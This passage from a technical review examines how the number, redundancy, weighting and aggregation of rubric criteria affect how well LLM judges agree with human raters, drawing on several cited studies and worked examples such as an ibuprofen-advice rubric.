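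More importantly, a filter for measurability doesn't detect redundancy, so ten paraphrases of one clear question would all pass. The criteria most likely to fail require judgement, such as whether a patient could follow the answer, and they may be the only ones covering their sub-concept. Filtering could therefore make the rubric less complete and more repetitive.

CalibratedRubric then selects a smaller set from the criteria that pass. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each criterion. It then favours criteria that measure abilities the chosen set doesn't yet measure well. On one financial dataset, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked 15 systems about as well as 131 chosen at random, so most of the criteria were evidently unnecessary for the ranking. However, the reference ranking came from other criteria in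 the same pool, so the test can't show whether the smaller set kept what people care about.

This step is also an imperfect check for repetition because it compares the criteria's difficulty, not their meaning. It may keep two paraphrases if judges apply one more strictly, and criteria on different sub-concepts compete for selection if they are equally hard. The method also assumes that a system's results on different criteria are independent once its ability is known. Paraphrases break this assumption, so the method overestimates how much information they provide. Yen's *Q*₃, a standard check for pairs of items that still correlate after accounting for ability, would be a natural test for repeated criteria, but Chen and colleagues leave it to future work.

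Smits and colleagues warn that choosing items by how much information they provide tends to favour items that resemble the rest. They describe a bank of depression questions that excluded physical symptoms such as loss of appetite because these didn't fit the statistical model. Questionnaires drawn from the bank were less sensitive to clinical change than older ones written by experts.

Han and Kim also use disagreement between judges, but they rewrite the contested criteria instead of discarding them. On news summaries, this raised agreement among five judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other criteria left agreement among the judges almost unchanged and, if anything, brought them slightly closer to the experts. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly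 improved. Disagreement between judges can help identify unclear criteria, but only people can decide what those criteria should mean.

### Why redundancy is hard to label

All these checks depend on someone deciding whether two criteria measure the same thing, and that decision can be unstable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a Japanese-language AI companion that kept short notes about itself and was supposed to merge repeated ones. A bug had prevented any merging, so they asked GPT-4o which notes were redundant. They tried three versions of the question on the 15 pairs of notes with the most similar embeddings.

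| Instruction to the judge | Pairs merged |
|---|---|
| Decide whether both notes concern the same underlying theme | 100% |
| Answer no if the subject matter differs | 6.7% |
| Compare the trait that each note reveals, not its subject | 40% |

The same model, given the same notes, called 15, 1 or 6 pairs redundant depending on the instruction. On a larger set of 398 pairs, the model called 5.8% redundant when asked in Japanese and 0.3% when asked in English.

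People did no better. Two members of the research team independently labelled a separate sample of 100 pairs, using the third version of the question. One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, but only nine pairs were labelled redundant by both, about as many as chance would produce (kappa = 0.02). When Ikeda and Ishikawa recalculated the share of notes the chatbot should have merged, the estimate ranged from 25.5% using the model's labels as the reference to 63.0% using one coder's labels.

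Notes about a chatbot's personality are vaguer than most rubric criteria, and there were only two coders, so labels for criteria may well be more consistent. But the ibuprofen rubric has the same ambiguity. Its criteria on ibuprofen and lisinopril share a theme but differ in subject, so the first instruction would merge them and the second would keep them apart. The overlap filter in Recursive Rubric Decomposition relies on a model to make the same kind of decision.

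Two people should independently label a sample of criterion pairs by asking whether an answer could meet one criterion and fail the other, and whether people would then score it differently. These questions are probably easier to answer consistently than whether the criteria are similar. The researcher should report the two labelers' kappa with any figure for redundancy. For pairs the labelers can't agree on, the researcher can score the answers twice, once with the criteria merged and once with them separate. If agreement with the human raters is about the same both times, the labelers' disagreement doesn't need to be resolved.

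## Collecting and combining the verdicts

The same ten criteria can produce very different scores depending on how a researcher uses them. The researcher can put all ten in one call to the judge or make a separate call for each, then combine the verdicts into an average, a weighted sum, or a single pass or fail. If agreement with people drops when K rises from 5 to 10, the added criteria may be poor, the longer prompt may have changed the judge's verdicts, or the rule for combining them may get stricter as K grows. A result about K therefore applies only to the procedure that produced it.

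### One call or one call per criterion

Separate calls cost more than a joint call, but much less than K times as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had three recent models give 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts, once with a call for each verdict and once with a call for each text. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, which has to cover every criterion either way. Two of the three providers also charged less for the instructions that every call repeats. The gap widens with K. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on health answers with two criteria each, and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten.

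Joint calls are cheaper partly because the judge reasons less. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about half as much reasoning when it judged the same criteria in one call. But a failed joint call loses more data. DeepSeek's nine failed separate calls lost nine verdicts, while its five failed joint calls lost 24. The study's main findings, on whether cheap classifiers can replace LLM judges, were the same with separate and joint calls.

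In a joint call, each verdict can also depend on the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by having judges assess the same criteria together and separately. On health conversations with up to ten criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both times for 88.7% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is much lower because one changed verdict is enough to break the match. If ten verdicts each matched 88.7% of the time independently, all ten would match only 30% of the time. Random variation can't explain this much change, because repeated runs of the same procedure agreed at least 98% of the time.

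On research answers scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria to a joint call can therefore change the verdicts on the existing ones. Changing the order of the criteria can also change the verdicts. When the criteria were reordered, all of Qwen3-14B's scores stayed the same for only 26% of the research answers.

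Verdicts that change between separate and joint calls don't necessarily get worse. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of health criteria in separate calls and 81.5% in joint calls, while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed on 72.9% in separate calls and 77.3% in joint calls. Training judges to reproduce their separate verdicts in joint calls made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its joint agreement with GPT-4.1 to 73.1%. Since GPT-4.1 is also a model, these figures don't show which procedure is closer to human judgement.

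A person's ratings on different criteria can also influence each other. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured this halo effect as the correlation that remained between scores for different essay traits after a statistical model accounted for other influences. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Whether judges or people showed a larger effect depended on the essays and the calibration. If the human ratings contain a halo effect, removing it from the judge could lower agreement with them.

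### Huynh and colleagues' comparison with human ratings

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared both procedures with human ratings. The results were mixed, although the researchers had expected split rubrics to agree with people better than overall scores did.

One task was scoring school essays written for three prompts in the ASAP collection. Prompt 1 asked students to argue for an opinion, and prompts 4 and 6 asked about a passage they had read. People had given each essay an overall score and, in a separate project, scores on four or five criteria such as organisation and word choice. The other task was judging how well 250 model outputs followed instructions. Three experts had rated each output from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its specific instructions.

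The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. To compare two procedures, they resampled the data 1,000 times and called the difference significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. They used a stricter interval when comparing three procedures.

In the table, "Overall" compares the judge's overall score with people's. The "each criterion" columns compare the judge's and people's scores on the same criterion, averaged over the criteria for each essay prompt. The "combined" columns compare the judge's combined verdicts with people's overall scores.

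| Judge and task | Overall | Each criterion, separate calls | Each criterion, one call | Combined, separate calls | Combined, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essay prompt 1 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.439 | 0.279 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o, essay prompt 4 | 0.695 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o, essay prompt 6 | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.595 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 | 0.474 | 0.340 |
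| Llama, essay prompt 1 | 0.576 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Llama, essay prompt 4 | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| Llama, essay prompt 6 | 0.666 | 0.613 | 0.573 | 0.637 | 0.592 |
| Llama, instructions | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 | 0.421 | 0.183 |

The clearest result is that asking about all the criteria in one call lowered tau on the instruction task. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.536 for the overall score, 0.464 for criteria in separate calls and 0.167 for criteria in one call. Huynh and colleagues found that both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when the criteria shared a call, while their answers in separate calls were distributed more like people's. The researchers suggest confirmation bias, where a judge's early impression of the text affects its answers on later criteria.

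The smaller difference between 0.536 and 0.464 is harder to interpret. The human answers on single criteria are only yes or no, while the judge's score is a probability that almost never ties, so even a perfect judge can't reach a tau of 1. If a share *p* of the human answers is "yes", the maximum is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.71 when *p* is one half and 0.57 when it is 0.8. The overall ratings have more levels, so their maximum is higher. The "combined" columns avoid this problem because they use the same human ratings as the overall score, and GPT-4o's separate calls still did worse there, at 0.474.

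On essays, the choice of procedure mattered less. Scoring each criterion in a separate call agreed with people significantly better in 17 of the 26 comparisons on single criteria. Scoring all the criteria in one call did significantly better in four, all with GPT-4o. Those four included content, the criterion listed first, on prompts 4 and 6. On those prompts, both judges did worse on language, listed third, when they scored everything together. This could be a position effect, but the criteria seem to have kept the same order throughout, so the difference could also come from the criteria themselves.

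Split rubrics sometimes agree with people better than the overall score does. On prompt 1, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five criteria than on overall quality, and on all five after Huynh and colleagues added three example essays and more background to the separate calls. They suggest that splitting helped because the overall guide for prompt 1 is especially complex. But Llama's overall score on prompt 1 had a higher tau than any of its criterion scores, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. On prompt 4, splitting gave Llama a small advantage in matching people's overall score (0.710 versus 0.700).

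Huynh and colleagues also blame the rules for combining verdicts. To avoid assuming weights, they ranked essays by Pareto dominance, which places one essay above another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The judges' scores are almost continuous, so a tiny deficit on one criterion is enough to leave two essays unranked. The criteria also included spelling and grammar, which the people giving overall scores for prompt 1 were told to ignore. On the instruction task, they used the share of "yes" answers, which gives a minor instruction the same weight as a central one. This may explain part of the loss in the "combined" columns, but not the 0.167, which comes from comparing the answers to each question directly.

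Disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can agree with them. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.792 where all three experts gave the same rating, 0.559 where two agreed and 0.220 where all three differed.

### Five ways to combine verdicts

The choice of rule can decide which answer wins. The five-criterion version of the ibuprofen rubric asks whether an answer is correct, says that ibuprofen can work against the blood pressure drug, warns about the kidneys, suggests a safer painkiller and is clear. Suppose the judge grades three answers:

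- The jargon answer is the one from earlier. It is correct but hard to follow, and it leaves out the kidneys.
- The wrong-dose answer recommends a harmful dose but meets the other four criteria.
- The plain answer meets every criterion except suggesting a safer painkiller.

The fixed weights in the table are 5 for correctness, 4 for the kidney warning and 2 for each of the other three criteria. For the learned weights, suppose a regression on human ratings gives correctness 50% of the total weight, the kidney warning and clarity 20% each, and the other two criteria 5% each.

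| Rule | Jargon answer | Wrong-dose answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed weights | 60% | 67% | 87% |
| Learned weights | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pareto dominance | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

The simplest rule is to score each answer by the share of criteria it passes, but this gives the dangerous answer the same score as the plain one. Fixed weights separate those two, though the dangerous answer still scores higher than the jargon answer. Sharma and colleagues use fixed weights from −5 to +5 and call criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mandatory. But even a mandatory criterion only adds to or subtracts from a weighted sum, so failing one doesn't fail the answer. Negative weights can help. For example, a criterion that subtracts 5 points for a harmful dose would lower the dangerous answer's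 score from 67% to 33%.

Learned weights can match people's priorities without anyone guessing them. They can also correct a judge that is consistently too strict. Rao and Callison-Burch found that all three LLM judges gave lower scores on average than people did on six of seven datasets with graded scales. But learning a weight requires many human ratings of answers graded on the same criterion, which is possible when all questions share a rubric but not when each question has its own criteria. The number of weights to estimate also grows with K, so a long rubric needs more ratings.

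A weighted sum also scores each criterion independently, even when one makes sense only if another is met. For example, an answer that gives the wrong dose still earns points for explaining clearly how to take it, though it shouldn't. According to Chen and colleagues, a method called GEAR addresses such cases.

### Rules that get stricter as K grows

An all-must-pass rule suits requirements where failing one cannot be offset by doing well on others, but it gets harsher with every added criterion. Suppose an answer meets all K criteria, and each verdict is independently right 95% of the time. The judge passes the answer only if all K verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.95^K.

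| K | Correct overall verdict | Accuracy per verdict needed for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

Most errors in the overall verdict are false failures. An answer that truly fails one of ten criteria would pass only about 3% of the time, because the judge would have to get that verdict wrong and the other nine right. If the judge tends to err on the same answers, overall accuracy falls more slowly as K grows, and if all its errors coincide, accuracy stays at 95% for any K.

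The share passed instead becomes less noisy as K grows. With the same independent errors, the good answer averages 95% at any K, but the standard deviation falls from about 10 points at K = 5 to 7 at K = 10. Even with identical verdicts, a study using all-must-pass could therefore find that more criteria hurt, while one using the share passed finds that they help. A compromise is to require only a few criteria and average the rest. For example, if an answer must be correct and include the kidney warning, only the plain answer passes.

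Pareto dominance leaves more pairs unranked as K grows. None of the three ibuprofen answers dominates another, because each meets a criterion that the others fail. If two answers each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, one dominates the other with probability 2(0.75^K − 0.5^K). This is 59% at K = 3, 41% at K = 5 and 11% at K = 10. Real answers are often better or worse on all criteria at once, which makes dominance more common, but a longer rubric still gives more chances for one criterion to prevent a ranking.

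### Weights that account for correlation

Shen and colleagues designed the weights in Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) to stop correlated criteria from counting too much, without using human labels. Their reasoning starts from a limit on how often the weighted total picks the wrong answer:

P(error) ≤ exp(−(*w*ᵀμ)² / (2*w*ᵀΣ*w*)).

Here *w* is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. The limit is lowest when the criteria point strongly towards the better answer and their errors don't add up. Finding the best weights would require μ, which depends on human labels. RRD instead assumes that the criteria would be equally informative once their correlations were removed, which leads to

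*w* ∝ Σ^(−1/2)**1**,

where **1** is a list of ones.

This corrects only part of the imbalance from repeated criteria. If a rubric contains *m* near-duplicates with equal variance, uncorrelated with the other criteria, the formula gives each a weight of about 1/√*m* relative to a unique criterion, so together they count about √*m* times as much as that criterion instead of *m* times. In the nine-criterion ibuprofen rubric, the seven correctness criteria would together count about 2.6 times as much as clarity if they were near-duplicates. In the earlier model with three independent parts, agreement with people would rise from 0.73 to 0.89, compared with 1.00 if the repeats were removed.

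The formula also doesn't distinguish a repeated criterion from a separate one that happens to correlate with it. RRD estimates Σ from the verdicts, so two criteria that agree because both are right lose weight just like two that share an error. An irrelevant criterion keeps its full weight if it is uncorrelated with the rest, and no weighting can make up for a missing criterion. Estimating Σ also requires many graded answers. A rubric of 20 criteria has 190 pairwise correlations, and if there are fewer answers than criteria, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be applied without adjustment.

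In Shen and colleagues' tests, these weights did better than equal weights and than weights chosen by a language model.

| Judge and test set | Equal weights | Weights chosen by a model | RRD's correlation-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

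With GPT-4o as the judge on JudgeBench, the correlation-aware weights beat the model-chosen weights by only about three of 350 pairs, but the order is the same in all four rows. Some of the gain over equal weights may come from breaking ties, since unequal weights rarely give two answers exactly the same total. When RRD searched longer for criteria, with the limit on rejected proposals raised from 15 to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 3.7 points with equal weights but only 0.2 points with correlation-aware weights. This fits the idea that correlation causes some of the harm from long rubrics, though the test set is small.

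### Weights from item response theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, weight criteria by how well they separate good answers from bad ones. Where CalibratedRubric estimates an ability for each system, their method estimates a single underlying quality, *z*, for each answer. The probability that an answer meets criterion *j* is

P(pass) = *F*(*a_j*(*z* − *b_j*)),

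where *F* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b_j* is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination *a_j* determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A model predicts both numbers from the text of the question and the criterion, and learns from the judge's verdicts. The answer's score is the value of *z* that best explains its whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior that most answers are near average.

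If *F* is the logistic curve, the method ranks answers in the same order as a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight is its discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues use the normal curve instead, so a criterion's difficulty also affects the ranking. If an answer of a given quality has a 90% chance of meeting a criterion, failing it shifts the quality estimate nine times as strongly as passing it. The method can therefore separate answers that meet the same number of criteria. With all discriminations equal, it separated 83.3% of such ties on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science one.

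This approach reduces the influence of criteria that are only weakly related to overall quality, such as vague ones that good and bad answers meet equally often. But it can worsen the effect of uneven repetition. In the nine-criterion ibuprofen rubric, the seven criteria on correctness would largely determine *z*. Clarity would look like a poor measure of quality and probably get a low weight, even though it is the only criterion for its sub-concept. RRD's formula would instead give clarity more weight than the repeated criteria.

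Repeated criteria also break the model's independence assumption, as they do in CalibratedRubric. Even after accounting for quality, Yazdani and colleagues found more dependence than chance would produce among the criteria with the most similar wording. They suggest using several quality scores for rubrics with trade-offs, since one score can't represent an answer that becomes more complete but less clear.

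The method was tested as a training reward, not for agreement with people. Training the main model with it instead of the usual weighted sum raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points, but the change made almost no difference for two other models. Estimating discriminations seems to add little. When the method predicted one verdict from the others, its accuracy measure was 79.5% with estimated discriminations and 79.4% with equal ones.

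The method can also choose which criteria to judge. Training with half of the criteria judged worked about as well as the usual method with all of them. A rubric of 20 criteria would produce only about ten verdicts per answer, so a study that uses such a method should report both the number of criteria in the rubric and the number judged per answer.

### Binary and ternary verdicts

A researcher has to choose a scale for each verdict as well as a rule for combining them. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues compared verdicts from three LLM judges with those of nine human annotators. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels (satisfied or not) and 0.53 to 0.57 with three (satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied). They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart.

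The difference of about 20 points is weaker evidence for binary grading than it looks. The binary verdicts came from the ternary ones, with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Any disagreement between those two levels therefore disappears, although the original verdicts are unchanged. Macro F1 is also averaged over two classes instead of three, and the missing class is usually the hardest to agree on.

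Suppose people mark 50 of 100 criteria as satisfied, 20 as partially satisfied and 30 as not satisfied. The judge uses each level as often as people do, and agrees with them on 42 of the satisfied criteria, 6 of the partially satisfied and 20 of the not satisfied. Macro F1 is 0.60 on these three levels, but the same verdicts give 0.84 if "partially satisfied" is counted as "not satisfied".

Merging the levels also removes partial credit from the total, which lowered the best system's score from 67.7% to 61.5% but left the ranking of the three systems unchanged. The wording of the criteria had about as large an effect as the scale. When a language model expanded the human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro F1 on the binary scale fell by 19 to 22 points. A direct test of the scale would have judges and people give yes-or-no verdicts from the start and check whether the total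 scores agree better with people's overall ratings.

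## What published sweeps of the count have found

A sweep directly tests whether a judge agrees best with people at some number of criteria, by grading the same items with rubrics of several sizes. The published sweeps are hard to compare because they count different things as K, and two of them measure how well a model performs after training on the judge's scores rather than how well the judge agrees with people. They give some evidence that a rubric can be too short, but very little that it can be too long.

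### Adding branches and levels

Two early methods let a model decide how to split a judgement. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) had a model write criteria for each question, score two answers on each criterion in a separate call, and merge the scores into a preference. The model also chose the number of criteria, which they call the branching factor, so their main results compare splitting with not splitting. They also include a control that is relevant to any sweep of the count.

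The test used writing questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot conversations with human preferences. With Llama 2 70B as the judge, agreement with people was 0.43 for a single direct comparison and 0.55 for Branch-Solve-Merge. Repeating the overall judgement as many times as there were criteria and taking a majority vote gave 0.52, so repeated voting without criteria produced three-quarters of the gain. If a sweep makes a separate call for each criterion, adding criteria also adds calls, and agreement may rise only because random errors average out.

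*HD-EVAL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of levels of criteria. GPT-4 split each evaluation task into criteria, then split the most important of those into four smaller ones, up to three levels deep. It scored each text on every criterion, and a small neural network, trained on half of the human ratings, predicted the other half from these scores. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings when Liu and colleagues removed levels, starting with the lowest.

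| Levels of criteria | Summaries | Chat replies | Sentences about hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.535 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |

Agreement rose with each added level, except that the first level did not raise it on chat replies. However, the top row is GPT-4's own score, while the other rows also used human labels. When a plain average replaced the trained network, the full three-level tree reached 0.555, 0.600 and 0.406. Its advantage over no criteria shrank from 0.079 to 0.017 on summaries, and on the hotel sentences it did worse than no criteria. The extra criteria evidently contained useful information, but human labels were needed to find the right weights for them.

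Liu and colleagues also ran something closer to a sweep of K on the chat replies. They ranked the criteria by how much the network's predictions depended on each, then added them in that order, retraining the network as the list grew. Agreement generally rose with the number of criteria, but the most important ones alone came close to the full set. This looks like the plateau that redundancy alone would produce, but adding the most important criteria first would also produce it.

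### Shorter and longer checklists

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) varied the length of checklists. GPT-4o wrote a list of yes-or-no items for each question, then new lists with half as many items and one and a half times as many. Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o, answered the items and then gave an overall verdict, ten times per case.

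The human labels came from two datasets. LLMBar has 885 pairs of answers, each with a human choice between them, and its checklists averaged 2.3, 4.6 and 7.0 items at the three lengths. InFoBench has 250 answers that experts scored from 1 to 5, and its checklists averaged 2.5, 4.9 and 7.3 items. The questions, judges and procedure stayed the same across lengths, but GPT-4o wrote each list afresh, so the lists also differed in content and the short ones were not subsets of the long ones.

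No checklist length was consistently best. Furuhashi and colleagues compared the three lengths with three other ways of writing a checklist and with no checklist, and reported the best and worst option for each judge. In pairwise comparison, Qwen2.5-32B did best with the short and long lists, while Qwen2.5-7B did worst with the short ones. In direct scoring, long lists were the best option for Qwen2.5-32B and the worst for Mistral Small 24B, and short lists were the best for Gemma 2 9B. The results table also lists long checklists as both best and worst for Gemma 2 27B, which must be a mistake.

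In direct scoring, the middle length was the worst of all the options for four of the eight judges, the opposite of an intermediate peak. I would not read much into this dip, though, because the paper has no significance tests for differences between lengths, and a range of about 2 to 7 items can't show what happens at 20.

On pairs, using any checklist usually helped, since having none was the worst option for six of the eight judges.

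The paper's significance tests address a different question, whether to use a checklist only on hard cases. Each judge first gave several verdicts without a checklist. If those verdicts disagreed by more than a threshold, the judge graded the case again with the checklist; otherwise, the first result stood. In pairwise comparisons, this selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B accounted for 12 of the 20, and four judges showed no significant difference with any checklist. In direct scoring, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. For some judges, then, the best K varies from case to case, and a single overall question is enough when the judge answers it consistently.

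Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for individual items that lowered agreement. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they took checklists that had moved the judge's score away from the human score and removed one item at a time. Removing the item brought the two scores closer for 42.0% of items on LLMBar and 40.7% on InFoBench. Most of these effects were small, and some are probably noise, because regrading an answer with the same checklist can also change its score.

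Furuhashi and colleagues then read the items with the largest harmful effects and judged 87% of them reasonable. About 77% of those matched criteria that people had written. They think this suggests the human ratings are inconsistent, and the experts' scores on InFoBench did correlate at only 0.35 on the easy questions and 0.52 on the hard ones. The judge may also have misapplied sound items or given minor ones too much weight. Either way, someone who deletes items until agreement peaks could delete requirements that people endorse.

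### Up to 20 candidates per training pair

The sweep in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* has the most human labels. Its test set, HPDv3, has 14,400 pairs of images, each pair made from the same text prompt and labelled with a human choice. Without a rubric, the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, matched the human choice 67.2% of the time. With a rubric, agreement rose with each increase in K, from 69.8% at K = 1 to 70.2% at 5, 72.1% at 10 and 74.4% at 20.

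K is the number of candidate rubrics per training pair. All the candidates are merged into one rubric, which the judge reads in a single call. Each candidate covers several aspects of quality, so K = 1 does not mean a rubric with one criterion. If the sweep used 100 training pairs, the number the paper mentions elsewhere, K = 1 supplied about 100 candidates and K = 20 about 2,000.

The paper concludes that each additional candidate contributes something new. That may be right, but the paper doesn't measure redundancy or report the length of the merged rubrics. Twenty candidates might produce a longer rubric than five, or one of the same length with better content because the merging step had more to choose from. Merging may also remove most of the repetition before the rubric reaches the judge, in which case the sweep can't show the effect of repetition.

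The results have no error bars, but with 14,400 pairs the standard error is at most 0.4 points. Differences between separate experiments are probably a better guide to the uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy differed between the paper's two tests on this dataset by 0.7 points without a rubric and 0.9 with one. The 0.4-point gain from K = 1 to K = 5 is too small to distinguish from such variation, but the 4.2-point gain from K = 5 to K = 20 is much larger.

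Human examples improved accuracy far more than changing K did. At K = 5, showing the rubric writer some human choices and the reasons for them raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%. That is a gain of 14.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the whole sweep of K. The examples came from the benchmark's own training data, so they may have taught the rubric writer what these particular raters like.

Most of that gain came from reducing position bias, the tendency to favour an image because of where it appears. The examples raised accuracy from 86.0% to 90.1% with the images in their original order, and from 54.4% to 79.8% with the order reversed. The sweep reports only the average of the two orders, so reduced position bias could also explain part of its gains.

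### Performance after training

Two other sweeps used the rubric scores as a training reward and evaluated the trained model. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators this way in *RubricRL*. For each text prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a pool of criteria and selected the most important ones. It then marked each generated image yes or no on every selected criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria the image passed.

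Feng and colleagues varied the number of selected criteria used to train one image generator, built on the language model Phi-3. They tested it on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. The generator scored 76.2% before this training. The table gives its overall score afterwards and its scores in the three hardest of the six categories.

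| K | Overall | Counting | Position | Colours matched to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.7% | 46.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 61.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| 12 | 84.3% | 61.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

The rise from 4 to 10 is substantial, and missing sub-concepts are a likely cause. In the selection prompt, o4-mini is instructed to reserve six or seven of the ten criteria for fidelity to the image prompt, including counts and positions, and the rest for visual quality. Four criteria can't cover all of that, so counting, which improved most, may often have been left out. The selection prompt also mentions GenEval, so the criteria suit this benchmark unusually well.

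The overall score falls by only 0.4 points from 10 criteria to 12. The reported fractions suggest that each category has 320 to 400 images, which would put the standard error of the overall score at about 0.7 points. The whole decline comes from the position category, where the generator got 13 fewer images right out of 400. The average score over the other five categories was slightly higher with 12 criteria than with 10. Feng and colleagues suggest that long lists include redundant or weakly relevant criteria, but they didn't measure this, and they report one result for each number of criteria.

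The study compared o4-mini's verdicts with people's and found that 94.8% matched. The comparison used ten criteria per prompt, so it doesn't show whether agreement changes with the number of criteria.

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching for passages. At each step, a second model writes K criteria for the agent's action and gives K scores, and the average score is the reward. To compare values of K, Tian and colleagues reused the same example searches, had the criteria rewritten for each K, and repeated the training. They tested the agent, which is based on Qwen3-4B, on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two sources. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, and F1 here measures word overlap with the reference.

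| K | Exact match | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 205 | 53.5% |
| 3 | 42.8% | 214 | 55.1% |
| 5 | 41.4% | 207 | 54.3% |
| 7 | 40.6% | 203 | 53.6% |
| 9 | 42.4% | 212 | 55.2% |

Exact match is highest with three criteria, but three beats nine by only two questions, and F1 is highest with nine. With 500 questions, the standard error of each percentage is about 2.2 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst settings. Because every setting was tested on the same questions, the comparison is somewhat more precise than that. But Tian and colleagues also used these 500 questions to pick the best checkpoint of each training run, which inflates every score and adds noise.

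This sweep is the only one of the five that measured redundancy. Tian and colleagues converted each criterion into an embedding, grouped the criteria for each step with K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into clusters, and counted each cluster as a theme. Nine criteria covered about three themes on average, and the number of themes per criterion roughly halved from three criteria to nine. These figures imply that three criteria covered about two themes, so tripling the number of criteria added only about one theme. The exact numbers depend on how the algorithm sets the number of clusters.

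Nearly all the repetition at large K was paraphrase. Tian and colleagues argue that it does no harm, because it lets the model give important themes more weight. Their results don't show that it does harm either. If redundancy had lowered the scores at five and seven criteria, the score at nine should have been lower still, but it nearly matched the score at three.

Repetition may also work differently here than with an ordinary LLM judge. The scoring model condenses the whole list into one set of numbers and produces all K scores from that, so a repeated criterion doesn't get a separate verdict. The content of the criteria had a larger effect than their number. Replacing the criteria written for each step with three fixed ones lowered exact match from 42.8% to 38.0%, a drop more than twice the range of the sweep.

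### The sweeps compared

| Source | What K counts | Values of K | Outcome | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Criteria, most important first | Up to the full tree | Correlation with human ratings | Rises, then levels off | Average of five random samples |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Checklist items | Means of about 2, 5 and 7 | Agreement with human choices and scores | No consistent best length | No test of length |
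| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Candidates per training pair | 1, 5, 10, 20 | Agreement with human image choices | Rises from 69.8% to 74.4% | Up to 0.9 points between experiments |
| Feng and colleagues | Criteria per prompt | 4, 8, 10, 12 | Image quality after training | Rises to 10, then about level | Standard error about 0.7 points |
| Tian and colleagues | Criteria per step | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Correct answers after training | Highest at 3, no clear trend | Standard error about 2.2 points |

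### How far the results support a peak

Only the two training sweeps have their best result at an intermediate K, and in both, the decline at higher K is within the margin of error. Chance alone would also often put the best result at an intermediate K. If K made no difference and each of five settings were equally likely to score best, one of the middle three would do so 60% of the time.

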